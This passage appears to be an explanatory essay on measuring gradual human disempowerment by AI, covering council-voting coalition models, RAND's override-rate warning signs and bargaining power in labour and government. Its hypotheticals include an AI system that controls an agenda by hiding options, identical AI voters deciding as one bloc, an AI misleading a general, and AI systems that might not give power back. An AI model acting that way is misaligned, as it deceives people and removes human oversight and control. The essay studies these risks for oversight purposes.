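After two members lose their seats, people still make every decision, but fewer of them have a vote. If two AI systems join the original five members instead, people can still pass a budget by themselves, but four of them must agree. With six AI systems, the five people need an AI system's vote even when they all agree.

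If the six AI systems are copies that always vote the same way, they act as one voter with six votes and decide everything. This matches the end state in the model, where a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. A human dictator would also match it, so researchers also need to record who belongs to the coalition.

Agenda control would not appear in the table. Suppose the council still has five human members, and an AI system prepares their options. The system rejects keeping every school open as wasteful and offers a choice between closing two schools and closing four. All five members would have preferred to close none, but they vote unanimously to close two. To detect this, an auditor would need a record of the options the system left out.

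In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux suggested three warning signs: how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and whether an AI system handles one task or many. He considered the trend more important than any single reading, because thousands of decisions to delegate, each sensible on its own, can leave nobody really deciding.

The override rate alone doesn't show whether officials are catching the AI system's mistakes. Suppose they used to override 20 of every 100 recommendations and now override 2. If the system used to make 20 mistakes and now makes 2, the officials may still be catching all of them. If it still makes 20, they are missing at least 18. An auditor could tell the difference by adding deliberate mistakes and seeing whether anyone noticed.

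Boudreaux gave three reasons people might not be able to regain control. AI systems would have to agree to give power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from many institutions would be expensive. Moon and Boudreaux therefore recommended that organizations test whether they could restore human decision-making, and that governments consider minimum levels of human participation in areas such as elections and defense. In June, RAND was still developing "agency audits" to assess how each new AI model might affect human decisions.

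Low tractability is a weaker explanation for why no such model existed before 2026. The economist Kenneth Arrow laid the foundations of modern social choice theory around 1950, and counting coalitions does not require advanced AI. Other researchers have since used the same mathematics in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) to study the reverse problem of how groups of people could collectively control AI systems.

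### Measuring bargaining power

Heavy dependence on AI advice and loss of bargaining power can each occur without the other. Sharma and colleagues deliberately left resources and freedom out of their definition, so that even a prisoner can be situationally empowered. A laid-off worker who understands what has happened and protests in their own words would also count as empowered, even if the protest had no effect. A general whom Claude had misled about the course of a war would count as disempowered while still commanding an army.

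Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that gradual disempowerment could occur with or without the kind of disempowerment they measured. They suggest the two could be connected because people who work with AI may outcompete people who work without it. If the joint work poorly reflects the values of the people using AI, more of the economy and culture could drift away from what people want. This is closer to the cultural part of Kulveit's argument than to the labor-leverage model.

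RAND's approach comes closer to measuring leverage because it deals with power in groups, but strikers usually influence a decision from outside the group that makes it. A parliament with only human members and no AI advisers would look healthy by Moon and Boudreaux's measures, even if the state no longer needed anyone's taxes.

Researchers could extend the model by counting everyone whose cooperation a government needs. Suppose breaking up a protest takes a president, one commander and 500 police officers. The smallest group that can do it has 502 people, and the protesters have protection because the officers might refuse. If drones with ten operators replace the officers, the group shrinks to 12 and the protesters lose much of that protection, even though nobody's vote has changed.

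Other formal work from 2026 has a similar gap. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) defines power as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals, but does not examine people's ability to influence what others can achieve, which strikers rely on. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses a scale from 0, for no meaningful human agency, to 1, for strong human influence. The scale does not specify how that influence is distributed, so it cannot distinguish a democracy from rule by a few people. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models how an AI system that can only talk gains influence as its user stops questioning it. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field, helped fund this paper, so it was supporting mathematical work on disempowerment by August 2026, though on personal advice rather than leverage.

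Several kinds of data would bear directly on bargaining power:

- **Government revenue:** the share that comes from taxing work, and whether spending on schools and health care falls after that share does.
- **Strikes:** how much production continues without the strikers, and how much of what they asked for they obtain.
- **Coercion:** how many soldiers, police officers and officials a government needs to carry out an order that most people oppose.
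- **Responsiveness:** how often governments adopt policies that most citizens want but that wealthy people and large firms oppose.

Much of this measurement does not require new technology, because governments have kept tax records and strike statistics for decades. These records could not have shown AI's effects before it replaced many workers, but researchers could have studied the effects of earlier automation, such as how container shipping changed dockworkers' power to stop a port.

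The comparisons would be difficult. Firms with strong unions may automate first because their workers have leverage, so a simple comparison could make automation look harmless to unions. Changes in labor law and union membership also affect strikes. Following the same workplaces before and after they automate would help with these problems. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* similarly suggests long-term studies to detect disempowerment in armed forces early.

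The number of strikes alone would be misleading. Strikes could disappear because employers concede as soon as workers threaten to strike, or because workers know that striking is useless. Pay settlements would help distinguish the two cases, since workers whose threats still work should keep winning raises that employers would not otherwise have offered.
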